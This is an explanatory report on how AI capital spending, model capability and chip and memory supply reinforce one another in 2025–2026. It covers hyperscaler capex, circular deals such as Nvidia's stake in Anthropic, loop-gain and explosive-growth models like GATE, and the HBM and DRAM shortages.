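# How AI investment, model capability and chip supply reinforce one another, and what could reverse the cycle

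## What the investment loop is and who takes part in it

In the AI investment loop, spending on computing equipment, the capability of AI models and the revenue from those models depend on one another. Companies buy specialised chips and install them in data centres. Spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power equipment, is called capital expenditure, or capex. AI developers use the chips' computing power, known in the industry as compute, to train better models and run them for more customers. Investors respond to growing sales by putting in more capital, and the companies buy more chips.

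### Following a dollar round the loop

A deal from November 2025 shows how short the investment loop can be. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft relies mostly on Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so some of Nvidia's investment can come back to it as sales. Some investors worried that such circular deals overstate demand for AI. In this case, the two suppliers would invest at most $15 billion, half of Anthropic's bill, and Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

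Most dollars take a longer route through the loop. For example, an investor might buy new shares in a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A lab's two largest costs are computing and staff. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud and internet companies that own most AI compute: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. An ordinary cloud customer, such as a bank that rents AI servers, pays a hyperscaler or neocloud directly, so its money enters the loop without passing through a lab.

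According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), companies that rent out chips usually charge per chip per hour, plus fees for storage and network use. Large customers instead negotiate contracts and typically commit to a minimum yearly spend.

The cloud company then spends the dollar on equipment and buildings. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about 65 cents of each infrastructure dollar on servers and networking and 35 cents on data centres. Assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro build the servers around chips from Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom. These designers outsource most of their manufacturing. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make the processors, and Micron and its Asian competitors supply the memory.

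Most of the money spent on Nvidia's products does not reach the factories that make them. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, which means it spent about 25 cents of each dollar of sales on production. It puts some of the rest back into the loop by investing in frontier labs. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia had announced nearly $50 billion of these investments.

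Once the chips are running, the lab can sell access to its models. Businesses that build AI into their own software pay per million tokens (a token is roughly a word). Other firms and consumers pay a monthly or yearly subscription for each user. The lab spends the revenue on more compute and shows the sales figures to investors when it next raises capital.

Some companies fill several places on this route. Alphabet designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, owns the data centres that hold them, trains models in its own lab and sells the results. Meta, which has no cloud division, uses much of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements people see, so its paying customer is often an advertiser. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both companies credit AI with recent growth in their advertising business, though neither publishes figures that would let an outsider check how much AI contributed.

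### What each party promises in advance

Long lead times force almost everyone in this chain to order capacity before customers pay for it, and well before knowing what it will earn. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said that land, power and the building shell are "often two to three years out", according to SiliconANGLE.

| Participant | Sells | Mainly to | Commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
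| Investor | Capital | Labs, cloud companies | Money it recovers only if later sales justify the price |
| Frontier lab | Access to models | Businesses, consumers | Compute contracts; OpenAI's come to about $50 billion for 2026 |
| Hyperscaler | Rented compute, AI products, advertising | Labs, businesses, advertisers | Purchase contracts and leases; Alphabet's exceed $1 trillion |
| Neocloud | Rented compute | Labs, start-ups, hyperscalers | Debt on chips, long leases on data centres |
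| Chip designer | Processors and whole systems | Cloud companies, server makers | Orders with suppliers; Nvidia's stand at $390 billion |
| Chip factory, memory maker | Finished processors, memory | Chip designers | Plants that cost tens of billions of dollars |
| Paying user | Nothing; pays for the models | | Often a month or a year |

Alphabet's commitments consist of $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in leases and other obligations. Meta has close to $700 billion in leases and other contracts, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

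Nvidia's financial commitments have grown faster than its sales. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly because it was securing memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's production costs that quarter were about $29 billion, so at that rate it would take more than three years to use up what it has ordered. Nvidia has also agreed to cover some customers' rent if they default. Those guarantees could cost it up to $108.5 billion, nearly all of it for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will be the tenant.

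Subscribers can leave after a month or a year, but some of the data-centre leases run for twenty years. Everyone between the subscriber and the landlord is betting that new users will keep signing up or that existing users will pay more.

### Why the loop can run in both directions

Engineers and economists call a circle of causes a reinforcing loop if an increase in any part of it leads to a further increase in that part. In a balancing loop, a change leads to effects that counteract it. The standard example of a balancing loop is a thermostat, which switches the heating off when the room warms so that the room cools again.

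AI investment contains both reinforcing and balancing loops. Nvidia's Jensen Huang described the reinforcing loop in the company's November 2025 results statement: "We've entered the virtuous cycle of AI." A balancing loop works through prices. When companies all order chips at once, memory prices rise and a dollar buys less compute. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 capital spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion and gave rising memory costs as a reason, so part of the extra $20 billion pays for higher prices rather than more capacity.

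A reinforcing loop passes on decreases as well as increases. Suppose users spend less than a lab expected. Investors then offer the lab less money, the lab rents less compute, the cloud company postpones its next order, and Nvidia orders less from the factories and memory makers that supply it. With less new compute, the lab's models improve more slowly, and users have less reason to pay more next year. Whether a change in either direction grows or dies out depends on how strongly each link passes it on.

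A decline in investment would not exactly reverse the effects of its growth. If a company stops ordering chips, its installed chips keep running and existing models do not get worse. Long contracts also delay the effects of a decline, since Alphabet must pay its suppliers whatever happens to demand this year.

### Slower growth, falling spending and falling share prices

News reports often treat these as one event, and they can happen quite separately.

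Spending growth can slow while spending still rises. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the largest technology companies' investment, thinks it likely that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will together spend $1 trillion in 2027. That would be 37% more than the 2026 total of about $730 billion, so their suppliers would still sell them more than ever. But the growth rate would be less than half the 84% year-over-year rise that the four recorded in the third quarter.

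A downturn would be a fall in yearly spending on AI chips and data centres, for example from $730 billion one year to $600 billion the next. A company can lower its forecast and still spend more than it did the year before. Microsoft did this in October, when it cut its 2026 guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

A company's share price can fall while its capex rises, sometimes because of the rise. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day in July 2026 after the company raised its planned capex to as much as $205 billion and disclosed that its capex had exceeded the cash from its operations. Alphabet spent 14% more in the following quarter than in the one before.

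### The scale in late 2026

In February 2026, the four companies forecast spending a total of about $650 billion that year, according to *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). By the end of October, the total had risen to between $720 billion and $740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

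| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October | Third-quarter capex | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn | +118% |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | +114% |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | +80% |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn | about $45bn | about +30% |
| Together | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | over $210bn | +84% |

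The figures are Fitzgerald's, except for Microsoft's quarterly figure, which is the total minus the other three. Amazon and Alphabet more than doubled their spending in a year, while Microsoft's grew far less.

Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion, and the rest includes its retail business. But the table also omits Oracle, the neoclouds, China and everyone else. Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment worldwide at around $1 trillion in 2026, with a little under $600 billion of it in the United States. Another Goldman Sachs model gives $765 billion for the year, based on forecasts of Nvidia's chip sales and the buildings and power those chips would need. The gap between the bank's two estimates suggests how loosely "AI investment" can be defined.

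Ownership of AI chips is concentrated and becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google holds around a quarter of the AI compute that chip companies have sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is its own TPUs. To add up different chips, Epoch converts each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on its top rated speed. The percentages therefore compare rated capacity, which is not quite the same as useful work, and they exclude chips smuggled into China.

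By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, nearly all of it in other companies' data centres. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs. The labs can therefore expand faster than the world's stock of chips for now, by renting a larger share of it. Once they are using most of the stock, they can grow only about as fast as the industry adds to it.

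### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early forecast of the loop is *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. By his account, when he published it in June 2024, analysts who followed Nvidia still thought that the year might be close to the peak. One chapter, "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", argues that fast-growing AI revenue will draw many trillions of dollars into chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade. A cluster is a large group of chips wired together to work on one task.

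Aschenbrenner expected world investment in AI to roughly double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion in 2026. Spending has been higher than he expected. Goldman's narrower estimate for 2026 is 1.5 times his figure, and its broader one is twice his figure. The growth rate is closer to his forecast. His figures imply growth of about 80% a year, and the four big companies' capex has grown by about 70% a year from about $250 billion in 2024. That capex includes warehouses and ordinary servers, so the AI part has probably grown faster.

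The $1 trillion for 2026 pays for all the world's AI data centres. The chapter's title refers to a single cluster costing that much, which nobody has built yet.

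## When the loop sustains itself

If the links in the investment loop are strong enough in combination, the stock of AI chips grows faster and faster without further outside stimulus. If they are weaker, growth slows, though it can take decades to stop. Economists measure a link's strength by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another.

### Multiplying the links

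Suppose, for illustration, that 1% more compute makes a lab's models 0.4% more capable, so the elasticity of capability with respect to compute is 0.4. If 1% more capability brings in 2% more revenue, then 0.4% more capability brings in 0.8% more. If the lab always spends the same share of its revenue on chips, its yearly chip purchases also rise by 0.8%. The loop gain is the product of the three elasticities, 0.4 × 2 × 1 = 0.8. If customers respond more strongly and the revenue elasticity is 3, the gain is 1.2.

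A gain of one is the dividing line because a larger stock needs larger additions to keep growing at the same rate. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates this with a system that has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output. The 2 units it reinvests increase its inputs by 1%. At 400 units of input, it must reinvest 4 units to keep growing at 1%, which requires an output of 40. If output has instead risen to 80, the system reinvests 8 units and grows by 2%. For AI investment, the equivalent test is whether doubling the compute would more than double the revenue.

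If the elasticities stay constant, yearly purchases are proportional to the stock of compute raised to the power of the gain. Dividing purchases by the stock gives its growth rate:

growth rate = constant × stock^(gain − 1)

After a stock has grown tenfold with a gain of 0.8, its growth rate is 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63, times the initial rate. With a gain of 1.2, it is 10^0.2, or about 1.58, times the initial rate.

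### Why a weak loop levels off

Chips also wear out and become obsolete. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy built by Epoch AI, assumes that the stock of compute loses 30% a year in this way. Suppose companies begin by buying as much compute in a year as they already own. Purchases then add 100% a year and depreciation removes 30%, so the stock grows at a rate of 70% a year. How it grows after that depends on the gain.

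| Compute stock | Growth rate, gain 0.8 | Growth rate, gain 1 | Growth rate, gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 times the start | 33% | 70% | 128% |
| 100 times the start | 10% | 70% | 221% |

With a gain of 0.8, the first tenfold increase takes almost five years and the next takes more than twelve. Growth stops when the stock is about 410 times its starting size, because by then purchases only replace the chips that drop out. Purchases rise until that point, then stay level at more than 120 times their starting level. A gain below one would therefore eventually end the growth in chipmakers' sales, but it does not by itself produce a downturn.

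If the stock of compute rose above a plateau of this kind, companies would own more than their revenue could support. Their purchases would then fall short of depreciation, and the stock would shrink back towards the plateau. This would happen slowly, with only about 6% of a small gap closing each year.

The height of the plateau depends heavily on how much companies choose to spend. If they cut the share of revenue they spend on chips by a tenth, purchases fall by 10% at once. Less compute then leads to less capable models and less revenue, which cuts purchases again. Because the loop's gain is below one, the decline eventually stops, leaving the plateau 41% lower.

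### Crossing the tipping point

With a gain above one, growth does not level off. In the example, a gain of 1.2 produces the first tenfold increase in under two and a half years and the next in less than a year and a half. If nothing changed, the stock in the equation would become infinite within a decade. That is impossible for a real industry, so at least one of the elasticities would have to fall before then.

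A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system keeps moving in the same direction without a new push. The investment loop reaches it when the gain crosses one. The crossing would be hard to notice at the time. With a gain of 1.02, the growth rate before depreciation rises by only about 5% while the stock grows tenfold, and normal swings in chip orders would hide a change that small for years.

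A strong loop also makes a decline more dangerous. If the gain is above one, the chip stock has a critical size below which revenue cannot pay to replace the chips that wear out. Below that size, each loss of compute reduces revenue and purchases by proportionally more, so the stock keeps shrinking. In the example, the critical size is about 1/410 of the starting stock, far too small to matter. But it rises if companies spend a smaller share of revenue on chips, and cutting that share by 70% would raise it to the size of the starting stock. With a gain of 0.8, the same cut would only hold the stock at its starting size.

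Human population growth is one well-documented case of a loop that accelerated for centuries and then stopped. More people could farm more land and find better ways to farm it, so the food supply could grow faster than the population. By Forethought's figures, the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion in 2000. Its growth has slowed since.

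### Fast growth does not prove a strong loop

Compute can grow very quickly even when the gain is below one, if something outside the loop keeps pushing it up. Chip designers may fit more computing power into each dollar of hardware, or investors may put in more money each year for reasons unrelated to last year's sales. If this push grows at a steady rate, the stock of compute eventually grows at that rate divided by one minus the gain. With a gain of 0.8, the stock grows five times as fast as the push.

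This is why *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up while every outside input stays fixed. The paper, by economists led by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR, cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. At a gain of 0.8, an outside push of about 27% a year could sustain that rate, so the growth rate alone is not enough to tell which side of the threshold the industry is on.

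### Adding the software loop

Capability returns to the labs by more than one route. Better models bring in money for chips, and they also help researchers write better training algorithms, which make the next models more capable even on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strengths of all these routes. In simplified notation, growth in algorithmic efficiency speeds up by itself when

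*r* × *a* / (1 − *h*) + *v* × (*t* + *d*) + *a* × *v* × (*e* + *i*) / (1 − *h*) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity.

| Letter | A 1% increase in this | changes this by so many per cent |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | capability | the speed at which labs improve algorithms |
| *a* | algorithmic efficiency | capability |
| *h* | algorithmic efficiency | the speed of further improvement |
| *v* | capability | revenue, or the output of the whole economy |
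| *t* | training compute | capability |
| *d* | data | capability |
| *e* | compute for experiments | the speed at which labs improve algorithms |
| *i* | compute for running AI researchers | the speed at which labs improve algorithms |

The term *r* × *a* / (1 − *h*) is the software loop, which needs no extra money. Its denominator reflects how hard new ideas are to find. If each improvement makes the next one harder, *h* can be negative, which raises the denominator above one and weakens the loop. If past improvements help with later ones, the denominator is below one and the loop is stronger. The formula holds only if *h* is below one, since otherwise algorithms would accelerate without any help from AI.

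The middle term contains the investment loop. It includes the product of *v*, the response of revenue to capability, and *t*, the response of capability to training compute, as in the example with 2 and 0.4. This product can exceed one on its own, in which case the investment loop would sustain itself without any AI-assisted research. Data enters in the same way as compute, because a lab with more revenue can buy more data and a larger economy generates more. The last term combines money and research, because revenue pays for experiments and for AI researchers, who improve the algorithms.

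Loops that are each below the threshold can pass it together. Suppose the money loop stays at 0.8 and we ignore data. If *r* and *a* are both 0.4, *e* and *i* add up to 0.1, and *h* is zero, the software loop contributes 0.16 and the mixed term 0.08, for a total of 1.04. If *h* is −1 instead, so that each improvement makes further ones harder, the software and mixed contributions halve and the total drops to 0.92, which is below the threshold. Whether spending on data centres sustains itself can therefore depend on how much harder research gets as it advances.

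Revenue enters two of the three terms through *v*. If customers stopped paying more for better models, both terms would vanish and only the software loop would remain. Cunningham and colleagues have so far calibrated only that loop, and they roughly estimate that it falls below the threshold.

The money loop is harder to measure, partly because capability has no natural unit. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, the elasticity of capability with respect to compute is about 6.5 instead of 0.4. A revenue elasticity of only 0.12 would then give the same gain of 0.8. Because both elasticities depend on the scale, an estimate of the gain has to take them from the same one.

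The revenue in the formula can be that of one AI company or the output of the entire economy. The loop is already running through frontier labs' sales, but it has barely started, if at all, through economic growth. The labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

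The loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it, because the elasticities can change. Suppose AI speeds up work on only one of two algorithms that training needs. As that algorithm becomes more efficient, the other accounts for nearly all the remaining compute, and further progress on the first hardly helps. Some improvements are also limited, since software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary period above the threshold a "growth spurt".

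They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A model might get much better at tuning training code while customers see little difference. That would speed up the software loop but do little for the investment loop.

### When the whole economy is part of the loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. In the paper's model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. AI that designs better chips, for example, makes it cheaper to run more AI researchers, which can then improve algorithms. Higher output also pays for more research, adding an economic loop to this technological one. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together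 outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

In the simulation behind their best-known result, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output reaches infinity within six years. Economists call this a singularity, and it is best read as growth becoming so fast that the model no longer applies.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists' plain-language summary, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13% of tasks if AI performed the same share in every sector. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate would already have doubled. Growth rises steeply near the threshold, as in the one-loop example, where the same outside push produces faster and faster growth as the gain approaches one.

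Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in chip research. Forethought reaches a similar view, estimating a loop strength of roughly 4 for chip technology and 1.2 for software once AI has replaced the human researchers. This is only weak confirmation, because Forethought's note draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who both helped create the model.

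The 13% figure rests on a generous assumption about how tasks combine. That assumption implies that if AI workers did 13% of the tasks, each tenfold increase in their number would raise the total amount of work done by about 35%, without limit, even though humans still did the other 87%. In most real workplaces, the human tasks would soon limit how much work gets done. For example, a drug company with unlimited AI chemists would still have to wait for its clinical trials.

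Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but the six-year simulation leaves them out. They argue that explosive growth could still happen if AI took over new tasks quickly enough to offset the drag. Even then, an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth. The model is therefore better evidence that several weak loops can add up to a strong one than evidence for any particular date of an explosion.

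The economy-wide threshold is also a distant concern for the companies now buying chips. They need their own sales to grow, and they can achieve that for years by taking a larger share of existing budgets, while total output hardly changes.

### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

*GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, simulates the loop in three modules. The AI development module turns money into effective compute, which is the chips' raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms running on them. Better algorithms raise the effective compute of every installed chip, whereas better chip designs help only with new purchases. The model makes rapid expansion expensive by having the cost of new capacity rise faster than the amount added, to reflect shortages and the time needed to build chip factories.

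The automation module calculates how much work AI can do with a given amount of effective compute. Above a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI perform the same additional share of the economy's tasks. If full automation needs a million times the threshold amount, each tenfold increase adds a sixth of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. Some of the compute goes into training, and the rest runs "digital workers" that carry out the automated tasks. The macroeconomic module combines these workers with people, machinery and natural resources to calculate output. Part of that output is reinvested in AI, and the cycle repeats.

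In the model, a single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions, choosing whatever gives households the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The planner does not need to wait for revenue before buying chips, so the best choice can be an enormous investment in an industry that does not yet earn much.

The model's recommended investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Economist Andrei Potlogea and Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, who both worked on the model, explain why in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated AI could take over much of the work behind that sum. If AI could do all of this work at negligible running cost, bringing full automation forward by six months would justify spending $25 trillion.

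Actual investment is far lower. Goldman Sachs's broader estimate for 2026, around $1 trillion, is a twenty-fifth of the model's figure for 2025. Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap by making the model more realistic. They first assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, which barely changed the result. They then added uncertainty, with an even chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together the two changes reduced the optimal investment to around 15% of world output, which is still many times actual spending.

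They suggest further explanations, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits and the unknown cost of automating physical work. They also concede that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Its default settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the public introduction to the model, attributes some of the unrealistic results to the assumption that software can replace human labour in every task without equipment such as robots. Epoch AI warns in its user guide that the outputs depend on the model's assumptions and are not the group's forecasts. In its *Impact report 2025*, Epoch AI says it still has to calibrate the model with real-world data.

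Potlogea and Ho nonetheless take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The inference is weak because the planner counts every benefit to every household, while a company can count only what its customers will pay. Investors know that an investment can benefit the world greatly and still bankrupt whoever makes it.

### Competition, delays, debt and sentiment

GATE's planner has no rivals, but real labs compete, which can make the loop look stronger to each lab than it is for the industry. Suppose a better model raises a lab's revenue enough for a gain of 1.2, but half of the new revenue comes from customers who leave other labs. If every lab improves at the same pace, the revenue they take from one another cancels out, and the industry's gain is only 0.6. A single lab can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but prices rise when all labs expand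 together. If doubling the industry's budget bought only 80% more compute, that alone would reduce a gain of 1.2 to about 1.02.

Competition can strengthen the loop when discoveries spread between organisations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical study of AI-assisted research, shows that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A lab that copies a rival's training method, for example, gets the benefit without paying for all of the research.

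Delays limit how quickly any of this can happen. The same study finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle sets the pace of amplification. The simple equations above ignore lead times and assume that a chip starts earning money as soon as a company buys it. GATE includes some of the cost of building quickly, but its basic version assumes a planner who knows the future and never orders too much.

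None of these models includes lenders who might refuse to renew a loan, and *GATE* does not calculate interest rates. Debt can change the gain directly, because it lets companies raise their purchases faster than their revenue. If borrowing turned each 1% of extra revenue into 1.3% more chip purchases, the gain in the example would rise from 0.8 to 1.04. When lenders withdraw, companies may have to cut purchases by more than their revenue has fallen, which amplifies the decline.

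Investor sentiment may be the largest omission. Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute accumulates in proportion to revenue or output, yet they note that labs' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations. Those expectations can change within a week, even if the installed chips and paying customers stay the same. The same technology might even support either high or low investment, depending on what investors expect of one another.

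## How money becomes chips, and what limits supply

In late 2026, AI companies want more chips than the world's factories can make, so part of any extra budget goes to higher prices rather than more chips. The simplest models of the investment loop leave this out and assume that compute grows in proportion to budget.

### From silicon wafer to running server

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC prints many copies of a processor on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Its newest production processes have names such as 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, with smaller numbers for later generations. Memory makers separately produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly. HBM is a specialised kind of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer.

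In advanced packaging, TSMC places the die and its HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more connections between them than ordinary packaging does. Assemblers then build servers from the packaged chips, ordinary DRAM and general-purpose processors.

| Step | Main makers | Share of world supply used by four AI chip designers, 2025 | How quickly capacity can grow |
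|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced production | about 12% | Under two years for another factory in Taiwan; five to seven years for a new process |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% | Micron's next factory opens in 2027 at the earliest |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | over 90% | Nearly fivefold growth from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro and others | | Installation takes a few weeks to three months |

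Making and deploying chips takes months, even with free capacity at every step. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and starts packaging about 8 weeks before. The neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to start earning money from new hardware, though by the end of that year it needed only weeks.

The four designers in the table are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch AI published their shares in March 2026 and concluded that packaging and HBM, rather than processor dies, had been the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Designers that need more dies can outbid phone makers, which use much of the remaining die supply, but there are few other buyers to outbid for HBM because these four companies already use over 90% of the world's supply.

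These shares are weaker evidence of a shortage than they look. Manufacturers produce HBM and advanced packaging almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would use most of the supply even in a glut. The shares are also estimates, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips from each company's revenue. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

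### Which step is scarcest

The bottleneck has moved more than once. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded packaging capacity quickly, and the four designers' share of the output fell to between 80% and 85%. HBM then became scarce, partly because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

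In 2026 supply became tight at every step at once, and packaging is again a constraint. In TSMC's July results call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing packaging method from Intel because more packaging capacity elsewhere would let TSMC sell more dies.

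Dies have become harder to get too. AI chip designers are moving to the 3-nanometre process, where they compete for capacity with the newest phones. TSMC's managers told investors in January that the supply of its wafers, more than electricity, was the main limit on AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October the company was expanding, but customers kept asking for more. In *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 郑 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

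The memory shortage has spread from HBM to ordinary DRAM. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, points out that HBM uses wafers that could have become ordinary memory. AI agents have also added to demand because they run a lot of conventional software alongside the model, which requires more general-purpose processors, each with its own memory.

Memory is probably the scarcest item in late 2026. Its prices have risen several times over, and it was the main reason for the summer jump in Nvidia's supply commitments. But shortages can't be ranked by price alone, because TSMC holds its own prices down. Wei said that customers would not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, and that TSMC wants them to succeed. When TSMC can't make enough dies, its customers therefore mostly face smaller allocations rather than higher prices.

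### How the memory shortage absorbs investment

DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports these figures from the research firm Counterpoint. At the previous year's average price, the same shipments would have cost about $44 billion, so buyers paid roughly $155 billion extra. Some of this reflects a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory, but most of it comes from higher prices.

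Spending 1% more on DRAM bought about 0.03% more of it. AI companies got more for their extra spending because memory makers moved production from phones and PCs to servers. Memory is also only part of a data centre's cost. If it makes up 30% of the cost and its price doubles, the same budget buys 23% less capacity.

A one-off rise in the price of memory leaves the loop gain unchanged. Prices lower the gain only if they keep rising as the industry's budget grows.

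DRAMeXchange, a TrendForce service, estimates the physical shortfall in memory at only 1% to 2% of demand in 2026. Prices can still rise steeply because a server without enough memory leaves far more expensive processors idle, so cloud companies will pay several times the usual price. The price has to rise until other buyers buy less. Smartphone makers have been doing so and are cutting production, according to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, a summary of TrendForce's research.

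| Period | Rise in DRAM contract prices over the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Earlier record | about 35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53–58% |
| First quarter of 2026 (forecast) | over 60% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 (forecast) | 5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 (forecast) | 3–8% |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 (forecast) | 0–5% each |

If TrendForce's 2027 forecasts are right, DRAM will end that year between 8% and 31% more expensive than it began, based on figures reported by I-Connect007, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*. Server DRAM prices have risen especially fast. According to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026), TrendForce reported a 64% increase in the second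 half of 2025 and estimated a further increase of about 270% after that. Together, those increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive as in mid-2025.

Memory may still be hard to buy even though prices are rising more slowly. Some server buyers have long-term contracts that keep prices within an agreed range, so their prices lag behind the market. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that unnamed industry sources said in October that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's shortfall of 1% to 2%, so the larger figure may describe what the makers are offering particular groups of customers rather than their total output.

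HBM prices have not yet caught up with the rise in ordinary memory prices, because HBM makers usually agree prices a year ahead. By spring 2026 HBM had become less profitable than some server DRAM, which gave the makers a strong reason to demand more for 2027, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026). TrendForce expects the next generation, HBM4, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the memory in a chip with 288 gigabytes would cost about $7,000 to $12,700.

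Estimates of how much AI spending now goes to memory vary. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash storage will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the 2026 share at about 30%, according to Digital Today.

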